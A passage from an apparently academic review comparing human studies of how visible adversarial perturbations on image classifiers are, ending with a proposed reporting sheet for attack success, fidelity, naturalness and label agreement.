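
Images computed on an ordinary network might well look better. Bhattad and colleagues showed 598 people pairs of original and altered images for three seconds and asked which was realistic. Participants chose the cAdv image 47.6% of the time and the texture-transfer image 43.3%. But Fazlija's participants rated cAdv near the bottom of the scale. The two studies also differ in viewing time, the question asked and how carefully they screened participants, so the gap can't be attributed to the attacked network alone.

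Fazlija and colleagues argue that their results are not specific to the robust network. For each attack, they correlated the ratings with how many of four ordinary networks each image also fooled, and found values between −0.16 and 0.08. The changes were therefore about as visible in the images that transferred best as in the others. But every image in this check came from an attack on the robust network, so they didn't test what the same attacks would produce on an easier target.

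### Ratings of additive noise

None of the seven attacks adds norm-bounded noise, so the study doesn't show whether a diffusion attack looks more natural than PGD at 4/255. Laidlaw and colleagues had people judge noise alongside warps and recolouring in one experiment. But participants said whether two images were the same, which tests fidelity rather than naturalness, and the experiment predates diffusion attacks.

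Two studies that asked people to spot additive noise in single images found very different detection rates. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, 330 people judged whether bird photographs were perturbed. They nearly always missed changes of 1/255, but identified most images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people identified only 27.4% of attacked images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

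The bird study made detection easier because each participant saw five versions of each of ten photographs, from unaltered to perturbed by 8/255, and could compare them from memory. The perturbations also came from different attacks on different models.

Detection rates should also be reported with a false-alarm rate, the share of unaltered pictures that people call perturbed. If the false-alarm rate is 27%, people with a detection rate of 27.4% are doing little better than guessing. In the 2026 study, accuracy on unaltered pictures also fell at the smaller perturbation budget, so part of the lower detection rate may reflect general uncertainty.

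A second test in that study compared four attacks, all at 16/255. Ten people saw 40 attacked images, were told falsely that half were unaltered, and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because the forced choice makes these rates average 50%, they rank the attacks but don't show how many images would pass as unmodified. Still, attacks with the same noise budget can differ greatly in visibility, so a claim that an additive attack's images pass as unmodified needs a naturalness test as well as a budget.

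### A reporting sheet

The next table shows a completed sheet for the noise in the bird study and another for ACA in Fazlija's study. The two studies used different photographs and models, so the table illustrates what to report but can't be used to rank the attacks.

| Item | Additive: L-infinity noise | Generative: ACA |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Birds, 200 species | ImageNet, 2,966 photographs |
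| Access | White-box | White-box |
| Limit | 8/255 on every pixel value | 0.1 on the latent, none on the pixels |
| Success | Accuracy 73.7% → 0.0% (ordinary ResNet-50), 34.6% → 4.6% (robust) | 42.8% of correctly classified images (robust ResNet-50) |
| Fidelity | PSNR at least 30.1 dB, by calculation | TOPIQ 0.278, measured |
| Naturalness | Over 80% identified as perturbed, 330 people | −1.16 against 0.72 for real images, 50 people; equivalence test failed |
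| Label agreement | Not tested | Not tested |
| Cost | Not reported | About 2.5 minutes per image, 124 GPU hours in all; about £215 for ratings |

The success rates should be compared on the same basis. ACA's rate counts only photographs that the model originally classified correctly. On that basis, the noise succeeded on 100% of images against the ordinary network and 87% against the robust one. The sheet should also identify the network used to produce the images that people rated. The bird study describes it only as a ResNet-50 or a DenseNet-121 and does not report whether it was adversarially trained, which could affect how visible the noise was.

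The fidelity row is also incomplete. ACA's entry lacks PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS values for the finished images and for unattacked reconstructions. The noise entry gives a calculated minimum but still needs a measured average.

The missing label tests are the most serious gap. Labeling bird species requires people who know birds. ACA redraws whole objects, so even broad classes need checking. A separate group should supply the labels, so that looking for signs of editing doesn't influence what people say the picture shows.

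The share of images that fool the model, pass as unmodified and keep their label can't be calculated from a separate average for each condition. Suppose an attack fools the model on 90% of photographs, and 60% of those images pass as unmodified and 80% keep their label. The share that meets all three conditions could be from 36% to 54%. To report the actual share, the evaluator needs several ratings of each image. Fifty people who each rate 50 altered images provide 2,500 ratings, enough for ten on each of 250 images.
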